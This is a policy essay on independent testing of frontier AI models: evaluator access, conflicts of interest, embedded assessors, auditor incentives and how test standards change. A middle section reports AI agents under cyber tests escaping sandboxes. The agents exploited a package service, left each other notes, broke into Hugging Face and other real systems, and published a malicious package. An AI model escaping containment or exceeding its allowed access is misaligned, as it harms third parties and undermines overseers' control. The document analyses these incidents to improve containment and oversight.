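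The date of a test can matter as much as its length. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biological safeguards only after the limited release, and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best models. OpenAI could use this result to improve the safeguards, but not to decide whether to go ahead with the limited release. The unflattering number was published, which is some evidence that SecureBio controls its own reports.

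### AEF-1, heading by heading

The AI Evaluator Forum published a standard for these terms, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit research group, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members, including METR, RAND and SecureBio, and says the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard. AEF-1 is voluntary and includes a checklist on evaluation conditions and the evaluator's conflicts of interest.

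SecureBio, which helped write the standard, explains how it applies each of the five main headings:

- **Access and resources.** SecureBio asks for a version close to the one customers will get and another without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received, and says so publicly if its access was too limited to judge some ability or safeguard.
- **Conflicts of interest.** The developer may not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts. SecureBio takes money from some for-profit clients to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results.
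- **Analytic autonomy.** SecureBio chooses the methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public report. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information.
- **Transparent methods and results.** The report names the tests, tools, settings and model versions, gives the results and the dates of access, and explains how any shortage of access affected the judgement of risk.
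- **Sensitive information.** SecureBio withholds material that could help an attacker or that counts as protected intellectual property. A developer can't remove a result because it looks bad, and SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

Most of these rules require only disclosure. The rule against control by the developer limits what an evaluator may accept, but an evaluator that had far too little time can apparently still apply the standard if it discloses this. Disclosure still improves on normal practice. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, which used AEF-1 to help analyse twelve evaluation projects, had to judge their access and independence from outward signs because the contracts were secret.

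### Four days with Astra

SecureBio's checklist for GPT-6 Astra shows how to use such a disclosure. According to NPR, AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received four business days, spread over six calendar days.

Four days is a fifth of the standard's figure. In AISI's three-tier process, that is enough for the quick automated tests but not for the slower work that follows, so readers first need to know which tests SecureBio dropped to fit the schedule. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task within four days of testing, that is as worrying as a success within 20 days. A failure is less reassuring after four days, because the evaluators had less time to find better instructions or tools.

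Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. SecureBio (2026) had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, from 2 to 9 April, which included six weekdays. AEF-1 had come out four months earlier, and SecureBio got even less time with Astra, so publishing a recommended minimum has not been enough to make OpenAI meet it.

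Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Without such laws, an evaluator that refuses a five-day test may lose the work to one that accepts.

Financial auditing standards require an auditor to qualify its opinion or decline to give one when a client prevents it from gathering enough evidence. An AI evaluator given four days to test a model could likewise report what it found but decline to say that a dangerous ability was absent. This would give the developer a reason to allow more time, at least if it needed a clean opinion for a regulator or customer.

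### Conflicts that the checklist misses

One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about ties during a period before publication, which is 48 months at PNAS.

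Bak-Coleman gives an example from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. The answer was accurate because the question was too narrow to cover job talks. METR does not seem to have hidden the talks, since Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures. California's AB 1405 is stricter about past jobs, but it still lets an auditor join the client once the audit is over.

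AEF-1 also bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. The evaluator must disclose a competitor's shareholding but can still carry out the evaluation. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in April 2025, and Goodfire became an assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. Bak-Coleman says that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns shares, a reader would want to know, because an evaluator that a rival has invested in might be too harsh as well as too lenient.

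In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the broader complaint that many of the Forum's twelve members belong to a network that grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic AI risk, and that people move back and forth between these organisations and the AI companies. His evidence of ties is useful, but it does not show that any particular finding is wrong. Donors' incentives may also conflict, because a donor worried about catastrophe may welcome an alarming report, while one with shares in an AI company may not.

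Banning everyone with a past connection would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models. American heart associations have a milder rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with a relevant tie to a company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An evaluator could let a former OpenAI employee explain how OpenAI's systems work while others write the conclusions. It could also add questions about recent jobs and job offers to the checklist with little extra work.

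### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access to its internal models, documents or staff. Both Anthropic and OpenAI promised such arrangements in September 2026, after the summer's incidents with escaped AI agents. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its five conditions are:

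- The evaluator has editorial control and discloses and reduces its conflicts. No frontier AI company owns or governs it, does other significant business with it, or pays it according to its findings.
- The company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their findings. The company can redact only for a limited time and to protect specified interests, such as security and privacy.
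- The company can't retaliate over unflattering findings, and the evaluator can count on its funding even if it reports them.
- The evaluator gets access equivalent to that of the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

Anthropic had announced the first such partnership in mid-September with Accenture, a consulting firm whose evaluators would have employee-like access. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, NPR reports, and neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. Unless that business is minor, the arrangement fails the letter's first condition, because an Accenture team that found a serious danger would be damaging a product its colleagues were helping to sell.

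Accountants have had this problem before. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. Keeping the two teams apart inside Accenture would reduce the risk, but the firm would still have an interest in pleasing Anthropic.

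OpenAI's programme, announced in November, has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Staff from four AI safety and research organisations became "embedded assessors", each working on particular aspects of safety. They have access to some internal models, training processes and employees, and can publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that critics compared this access with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

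Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. One assessor, Apollo Research, disclosed that OpenAI must approve the employees it speaks to. If other employees approach Apollo's staff, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations before it fired him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise".

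OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. The September letter had proposed nonbinding standards. The right to ask for more interviews does not fully address Von Arx's concern, because she wants employees to tell evaluators about problems the evaluators didn't know to look for. Employees may decide to say nothing if they know that assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

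An evaluation can be narrow in scope if its claims are narrow too. Goodfire or Apollo Research might check one safeguard very well without reading anyone's messages. OpenAI would mislead the public only if it presented several narrow checks as oversight of the whole company. Access doesn't guarantee a useful finding, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests.

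The White House accord doesn't help much in choosing between the two models, because its promise of "an independent external auditor or evaluator" could cover Accenture, OpenAI's four assessors, or a firm that spends a week reading company policies. A stronger clause would define independence and state who chooses the evaluators, what they can access and who reads their report.

### Assurance levels and an overseer of auditors

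Two audits can have the same name even though one relied on company documents and the other checked them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine its systems, procedures and risks as a whole, while at lower levels they can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system.

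The paper recommends AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. The companies closest to the state of the art should aim for AAL-2 soon, which requires more non-public information and a broader view of company-level risk. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. OpenAI's assessors have some of the access that AAL-2 would need, but their assignments are probably too narrow to give them the company-wide view it requires.

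A high assurance level doesn't mean that a company is safe, since an AAL-2 audit could show quite convincingly that its safeguards are poor. Audit reports should therefore give the level beside the conclusion, along with the conditions that would invalidate that conclusion, such as a new release. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once the main assumptions behind them no longer hold.

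They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit listed companies, reviews some of their finished audits, and can fine or bar the firms. The AI version would write standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A separate accreditation programme would have several tiers and endorsements for specialised fields.

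The proposal includes standard terms of engagement to stop developers shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. On payment, it calls only for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. Several of its many authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more demand for audits. The recommendation would be less self-serving if an overseer could punish those organisations.

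### Competing verifiers and the credit-rating agencies

Fathom supports a version of the regulatory market, in which licensed IVOs would compete for developers' business. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that IVOs working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from political choices, which officials would still make.

Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replies that the credit-rating agencies already had government recognition and a market of this kind. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and paid the agencies to rate the bundles. If an agency refused to give the top rating, a bank could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency risked losing business immediately if it was strict, while the penalties for leniency came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

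Scholl adds that customers may not correct the problem. People who buy a building want strict fire rules because a fire could hurt them, but companies that buy AI may prefer a lenient verifier and more features because many of the possible harms would fall on others. He also doubts that Fathom's IVOs could discipline a developer, since their main sanction would be to withdraw certification and lose the client's fees. Clark and Hadfield's version of the idea lets private regulators impose lesser penalties.

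A simple calculation supports his worry about incentives. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If an unwelcome report brings a 30% chance of losing the client, publishing it costs the evaluator $3 million on average. If regulators catch one false report in five, the penalty for a false report would have to exceed $15 million to make honesty more profitable. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000, which in this example would be too small even if regulators caught every false report.

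If someone other than the developer assigned the evaluator's work, the evaluator would no longer lose the client by reporting honestly, and a much smaller penalty would be enough to deter dishonest reports. Scholl accepts that random assignment was among the solutions discussed for credit ratings, but objects that it would destroy the competition meant to make IVOs improve their methods. He has a point, but officials could assign more work to evaluators whose results hold up when checked, so that they compete on accuracy rather than on pleasing developers.

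Freedman's argument holds up better if the developer doesn't choose its IVO. He signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, so he presumably accepts that evaluators need protection from the companies they examine. The recommendations that California's governor released in November also suggest having officials assign IVOs. Scholl's objection is much stronger against a market where the developer picks its IVO and gains legal protection from the certificate.

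### A trial with accredited auditors in Gujarat

A trial of pollution audits provides some evidence of how such reforms affect auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports on the two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state already required many polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit by an accredited auditor, whom each plant chose and paid.

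The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

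Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The independent checks showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

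All the auditors were accredited, so accreditation alone had not produced honest reports. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones. This suggests that the old reports were false because of the incentives rather than because the auditors didn't know how to measure smoke.

The trial can't show exactly how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Its readings were also easier to check than an AI evaluator's findings, because an engineer can return to a chimney and take a comparable reading, while there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. If the developer preserved the same version of the model, a second evaluator could check whether the first one's tests gave the reported scores. But if the second evaluator got a higher score, someone would have to decide whether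 the first had been lenient or just worse at eliciting the model's capabilities.

Random rechecks are also less likely to catch falsification when there are few reports to check. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and engineers recheck 20% of all the readings at random, the engineers have an 89% chance of rechecking at least one false reading. But an AI evaluator might assess only a handful of models a year. If one of its reports is false, rechecking 20% of the reports gives only a 20% chance of including the false one. An overseer would therefore need to recheck part of nearly every assessment, for example by repeating a few tests chosen after the evaluator submits its report.

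Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators to choose from. If only three can test for biological risks and one has a conflict of interest, a lottery between the other two still stops the developer from choosing its evaluator. But both know they will work with the same developer again soon, so they may still want to stay on good terms with its staff.

### Paying from a common pool

A fund for AI evaluation could collect money from taxpayers, or from developers in proportion to their revenue, and pay evaluators at rates that don't depend on their findings. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse would both accredit and fund evaluators, and Anthropic's policy framework mentions pooled funding as an option. American accounting offers a partial precedent. Listed companies and brokers pay fees that support the PCAOB, although each company still pays its own auditor.

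A pool would help small evaluators most. Koivula and Tlaie warn that many could become financially dependent on the companies they assess, and may come to rely on regular contracts from a single one. They also mention individual evaluators who hold shares from earlier jobs at AI companies, often because they can't sell them for some time. Pooled funding wouldn't affect those shares, so evaluation organizations would still need a rule about who can work on which assessment.

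A pooled fund wouldn't solve METR's problem either. METR says it already takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products, but it depends on them for access to models, which a fund can't buy from an unwilling developer. The fund's governors could also put pressure on evaluators. If developers filled the board, an evaluator would have to please all of them instead of one, and if a single government agency controlled the money, evaluators might hesitate to report findings that embarrassed it. Fixed multi-year grants would reduce both kinds of pressure.

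### What accreditors and publication can fix

An accreditor has power over evaluators but not developers. It can refuse to accredit a firm that sells consulting to the developers it evaluates, limit the share of income that comes from one client, and require cooling-off periods. It can make evaluators keep records so that their results can be rechecked, and suspend evaluators whose results repeatedly fail those checks. It can also forbid evaluators to issue a clean conclusion when their access was inadequate, as accountants do. Most of these rules require the accreditor to examine contracts and payments as closely as laboratories. Without that scrutiny, evaluators can misreport results, as the Gujarat auditors did.

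No accreditor can make OpenAI give evaluators 20 days, provide a version of its model without refusals, or let employees speak freely. A law could, and so could a large buyer by refusing to use a model until the evaluator had this access. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them centrally also requires someone with authority over developers, because a company that benefits from choosing its evaluator is unlikely to give up the choice. An accreditor can give officials a list of qualified firms to draw from.

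Publishing the terms of access works sooner and needs less authority. Outsiders know that SecureBio had four days because it disclosed this, and Bak-Coleman found gaps in AEF-1 by comparing evaluators' published answers with what he could learn about their staff. If every evaluator published the number of days it was promised and given, the versions it tested and the reason for each redaction, readers could see whether a developer gave critical evaluators less time than friendly ones. Developers could not easily dismiss such a pattern as one evaluator's complaint.

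Publishing the terms can't protect an evaluator from losing access for being candid, and this risk may be greatest for evaluators with the most to disclose. The developer should therefore have to publish the terms too. Before relying on a report, a buyer can ask for the same seven terms and give any reassuring conclusion less weight if any are missing.

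## Changing the tests when a new risk appears

An evaluator with enough time, full access and a fair contract can still run a test written for older risks. To replace that test, somebody has to notice the new risk, draft a test for it and have others check the draft. An authority may have to approve the new test, evaluators have to learn to run it, and the owner has to retire the old one.

### How long each step takes

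The ranges in this table are rough estimates, based on published timetables where these exist.

| Step | Accreditation tied to a published standard | Accreditation with a flexible scope | Open protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the risk | Hours to months | Hours to months | Hours to months |
| Drafting a test | 12 to 20 months | 1 to 3 months | 1 to 3 months |
| Checking it | 8 to 12 months of consultation and voting | 2 to 6 weeks inside the laboratory | A few days for a code check, several months for a conference |
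| Approving it | 4 to 6 months, then an assessment of each laboratory | None in advance; assessors look at their next visit | None |
| Training evaluators | 3 months to 3 years | 2 to 6 weeks | 2 to 6 weeks, with nobody checking |
| Retiring the old test | Up to 5 years, until the next review | When the laboratory's own rules require it | The same day, or never |

ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. National members have 12 weeks to vote on the full draft and another eight to vote on the final text, so the two votes take nearly five months. Laboratories then need time to switch to the new edition. When ISO and IEC revised ISO/IEC 17025 in 2017, accreditation bodies gave laboratories three years, then extended the deadline because of the pandemic. ISO can leave a published standard for five years before reviewing it.

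A legal deadline doesn't necessarily speed up the writing of standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards supporting the AI Act by 30 April 2025. They missed the date, and the first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025. NIST tried to save time by drafting texts before the formal process began, but 16 months after announcing the project it had only an outline of its testing standard. NIST's *Outline* (2025) says the agency does not expect to maintain the text after handing it over.

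Most of this delay comes from waiting for a published standard, which accreditation doesn't always require. ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory use a method it developed itself if it shows the method works. If its accreditation has a flexible scope, a laboratory could have a new test running almost as soon as an unaccredited one. Drafting the test takes about as long for both, because the same few specialists have to understand the risk and build the tasks.

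### Nine doublings

The length of tasks that AI models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. A three-year standards cycle spans nine doublings:

2^(36/4) = 2⁹ = 512

The length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles three times between yearly reviews, an eightfold increase. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks that take a person 12 hours. Eight times that is 96 hours, or about two and a half working weeks. After three years at the same rate, the increase would be 512-fold, to 6,144 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

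The larger figure depends heavily on the rate. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, which Anthropic also reports, the increase over three years would be 35-fold. At AISI's estimate for cyber tasks, one doubling every 4.7 months, it would be about 200-fold. Anthropic accepts that the trend may flatten but thinks this unlikely.

The calculation also doesn't show that models will become 512 times more dangerous, since task length doesn't measure harm. A standard that requires evaluators to state their claim, record the settings and keep their logs could remain unchanged through nine doublings. But if the trend holds, a standard that names particular tasks will probably be out of date when ISO publishes it. The history of benchmarks supports this without any extrapolation. Scores on SWE-bench, a coding test, rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years.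 On CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published research, scores rose from about 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months.

The owner of a test can use the same arithmetic to plan its replacement. If the hardest task is *h* times as long as the tasks today's best model can complete, and the length models can complete doubles every *d* months, models will reach the top of the test in about *d* × log₂(*h*) months. If *h* is 16 and *d* is four, the test lasts 16 months, just long enough for an owner who reviews it yearly and needs four months to write new tasks. Tasks this long are expensive, however. If the best model can complete 12-hour tasks, the hardest task would take a person nearly five working weeks, and the owner may have to pay several people to attempt it before knowing how hard it is.

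The arithmetic covers only growth in an ability that evaluators already measure. In the summer of 2026, evaluators were unprepared for a risk that came from the tests themselves.

### Agents that reached real systems

When evaluators switch off a model's safeguards for a cyber test, they rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the model away from real systems. Containment failed that summer for three different reasons.

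At OpenAI, the agents found a previously unknown flaw. They were supposed to reach the outside world only through controlled services, including one that supplied software packages. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the agents exploited that service to reach the internet, where they found credentials that other people had exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, while trying to solve their assigned test, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

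Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations while working in a test environment at Irregular, the specialist firm that also tested Astra. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one scenario, the model attacked a real website that shared its name with the fictional target. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic later put the total at four incidents, all in tests built by the same firm, and a much wider scan found no others as serious.

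Like Anthropic's models, models from Meta and OpenAI compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the public disclosures to one faulty scenario. The firm also says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation involving thousands of simulations, which leaves little time to check the set-up by hand.

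AISI connected its agents to the internet to give them the tools a real attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### What the existing methods said about containment

Evaluators had plenty of general security advice, such as giving each program as little access as possible and using several layers of defence, but much less on containing a capable agent during a test. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to control conditions that could spoil its results, but that rule protects the experiment from its surroundings rather than the reverse. None of AEF-1's five main headings is about containment. The international network's guidance on automated tests, finished that same July, left most problems specific to agents for later.

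In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software company, argues that almost nothing written about agent security gave evaluators a way to score an individual sandbox. The one exception he found was an open taxonomy, published in March 2026, that divides a sandbox into seven layers, including network limits, logging and credential protection, and grades the strength of each from 0 to 4. A grade of 1 means the program inside can ignore the restriction. The taxonomy was still under community review when he wrote, and he may have a commercial interest in the subject. Even so, a grade of this kind would have given an accreditor something definite to inspect.

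Developers' own practice had gaps too. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI says its controls balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

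### How fast practice changed

Noticing the new risk was the slowest step. OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another on the package service in May, and around 26 May an internal team saw this and forbidden internet access. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to an evaluation, but those on call advised that it did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The next day the agents began using a different flaw to get round the controls. The company detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the Hugging Face break-in began. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to such an incident.

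OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in on 21 July led others to notice incidents sooner. Two days later, Anthropic started searching 141,006 of its own test runs, and within another day it had found the three incidents it first reported. The earliest was from April, so the evidence had been in its transcripts for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not detected the intrusions.

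| Organisation | When it found the problem | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 July | Began containment on 20 July; by mid-August had paused some training for two weeks and tightened its test environments |
| Anthropic | 23–24 July | Stopped cyber tests on 23 July; had resumed outside tests under new rules by 31 August |
| AISI | 28 July | Contained the incident within about an hour; resumed most of its paused tests around 1 October |
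| NIST, NSA and CISA | Held no tests of their own in this case | Published voluntary practices on 16 October |

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run cyber tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
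- Check that the task can be solved, because an agent facing an impossible task is more likely to look elsewhere.
- State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of making claims about the environment that may be false.
- Monitor each run as it happens and stop it if the model goes outside the limits.

OpenAI also promised to share recommendations with its outside testers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*.

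The American government published its own advice about twelve weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten practices, from limiting agents' access to notifying the government ("super intelligence" is the term federal agencies now have to use for AI). It also defines a near miss as an event that does no harm but carries a foreseeable risk of an incident. Some of the signs at OpenAI in May and June would have qualified at least as near misses. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the work builds on a NIST workshop held in May, so five months is a fairer estimate of the drafting time. That is still far shorter than an ISO cycle, partly because the practices are voluntary.

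OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI moved fastest because each could stop its own tests without asking anyone. Anthropic could also change its partners' practice within weeks because they need its models. The changes had drawbacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used for the activity it covers.

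They may also make some tests less valid. Irregular argues that a cyber test without internet access is less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. A model whose attack depends on looking something up will score lower without a connection. New results will also be hard to compare with those from before July. An evaluator that changes a test to make it safer should therefore run the old and new versions on the same older model, in a closed environment, to measure how much the change affects the score.

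### Ways to make rules less rigid

A standard can specify an outcome and leave the method open. For example, it might forbid agents under test from reaching any system outside the declared scope. That rule would have covered all three failures before anyone had thought of them, and it wouldn't need revision when sandboxes improve. But compliance is hard to prove. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 runs without an incident. An assessor who watched 100 runs at that rate would have less than a 1% chance of seeing an incident.

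A rule requiring evaluators to test the network connection before every run is much easier to enforce. That test would probably have caught Irregular's misconfiguration, but not the unknown flaw in the software OpenAI used. A containment standard should therefore specify the required outcome and a short list of compulsory checks, and only the list should need frequent revision.

Flexible scope lets evaluators change their tests without waiting for approval, but a bad new test may run for up to two years before the accreditor's assessors see it. Accreditors can limit this risk by requiring immediate notice of certain changes, which should include giving an agent internet access and switching off a safeguard that earlier tests left on. New tasks in the same sealed environment could go ahead without notice.

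Another option is to approve a method provisionally, with an expiry date. ISO does this with its publicly available specifications, which last up to three years. ISO may renew them once for up to three more, then must withdraw them or turn them into another kind of document. For tests of fast-changing abilities, a year would be more suitable. But somebody would have to pay for yearly reviews, even of methods that may still be sound, and if a replacement were late, the regulator would have to go without a test or extend the old one. A sensible compromise would let evaluators keep using an expired test to show that a model is dangerous, but not to support a claim that it is safe.

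Scheduled reviews prevent neglect but handle surprises poorly. If risks appear at random, a yearly schedule leaves each one unreviewed for six months on average, during which task length would grow about 2.8 times at Anthropic's rate. If a yearly review had been completed in June 2026, the next would still have been eleven months away when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. California's yearly reports on evaluators' methods have the same limitation. Regulators can add a trigger, such as a compulsory review within 30 days of any serious incident or near miss. False alarms would take up reviewers' time, and the trigger works only if somebody reports the event. The people running the test shouldn't be the only ones who decide what counts as a serious incident or near miss, because they may want to finish the test.

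### A standards taskforce for the EU

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed a permanent body that would combine several of these devices. Vetted independent researchers would review the EU's standards for testing general-purpose AI (GPAI) models about every twelve months, or sooner after a "qualified alert", a formal warning of systemic risk under the AI Act.

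The taskforce would help keep a list of systemic risks, with examples of experiments that could demonstrate each one. It would also set standards for the tests and for evaluators' conduct. It would approve outside evaluators, recheck their fitness on the same schedule, and audit the methods and results of developers, evaluators and the AI Office. Listing the risks and experiments together is a good idea because readers could see immediately when evaluators lacked a test for a new risk.

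Paskov and colleagues suggest placing the taskforce inside either the scientific panel that advises the AI Office or the AI Act's advisory forum. Its members would have to be independent of AI companies if it were part of the panel. In the forum, it could include industry experts and would sit alongside the European standards bodies, which have a route to ISO. The panel seems better suited to approving evaluators and auditing results, because a company's employee could hardly judge a rival's test impartially, and industry experts could still give evidence.

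The proposal lists several ways it could fail. The taskforce might not match industry salaries, and rules on consensus and conflicts of interest could slow it down. Extra procedures could discourage new evaluators when there are already too few, or make it harder for existing ones to try new methods. Standards could also give the false impression that the risks were under control. Paskov and colleagues would let the taskforce design its own procedures to avoid bureaucracy. That would help it move faster, but the same body would write the standards, approve the evaluators and audit their results, so it would need an outside check.

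If the taskforce had existed in 2026, an alert in late July could have started a review, but Anthropic would probably have changed its rules before the review ended. The taskforce could have helped more in May or June. Under the proposal, developers would give it their incident reports, and an outsider who read that agents were leaving one another messages might have taken this more seriously than OpenAI's staff did. This assumes that OpenAI would have classed the messages as incidents.

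### Whether openness is always faster

Open methods often appear first because openness speeds up publication. Their adoption depends on whether anyone with influence asks for them. The open taxonomy for sandboxes appeared four months before the break-in at Hugging Face, but no evaluator had to use it. Anthropic's rules came later but took effect sooner because testers had to accept them to keep working on its models.

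Open protocols can be slowest when a test needs to be retired. When models began finishing the longest tasks in AISI's cyber suite, the institute started writing harder ones. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI also warned that removing the limit on tokens would make the time horizon impossible to calculate reliably. If a public test has no owner, nobody is there to issue such a warning. The test still produces scores, and its long record of results makes it attractive for comparisons even after every strong model scores 98% and it can no longer show whether a new model is slightly or vastly more capable than the last.

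A test can also become unsafe without anyone changing it. Irregular now wants to recheck fictional company names before each run, because people constantly register new web domains. If a protocol is published, any reader could also register its fictional target's name. The owner can release a corrected version, but copies on other people's computers will keep the old name until someone updates them.

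An accreditor could order every laboratory it oversees to stop using a faulty version of a test from a set date. It could also make them check how the fault affected earlier results, since ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to consider this. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for buyers of AI tests, recommends recording the configuration behind every evaluation, so that an evaluator who discovers a fault months later can tell which clients it affected. An open project usually has no list of the people who have run its test, but it can at least name an owner, set an expiry date and have the software print a warning beside any later score.

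## Combining open methods with accredited testers

Some older fields combine openness with accreditation, using open review for the method and inspection for the people who apply it.

### Chemicals

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide must show regulators how the product affects people and wildlife. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, publishes methods for testing these effects. It has developed more than 160 of these test guidelines since 1981.

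National inspectors check whether laboratories follow the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice. According to OECD's *Testing of chemicals*, these principles cover the layout of storage areas, equipment calibration, the archiving of results and more. American regulators wrote similar rules in the 1970s, after discovering that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large contract laboratory, had fabricated animal data. Publishing a sound method does not prevent such fabrication. The national inspection programmes also undergo on-site evaluations, which are described in OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring*.

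OECD's *Mutual Acceptance of Data* describes a 1981 decision that requires members to accept safety data from another country if the laboratory followed OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. Seven non-members also take part. Each country must accept the data but can draw its own conclusions, so one regulator can ban a chemical that another allows based on the same study.

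A new method goes through four steps before it is ready to become a guideline:

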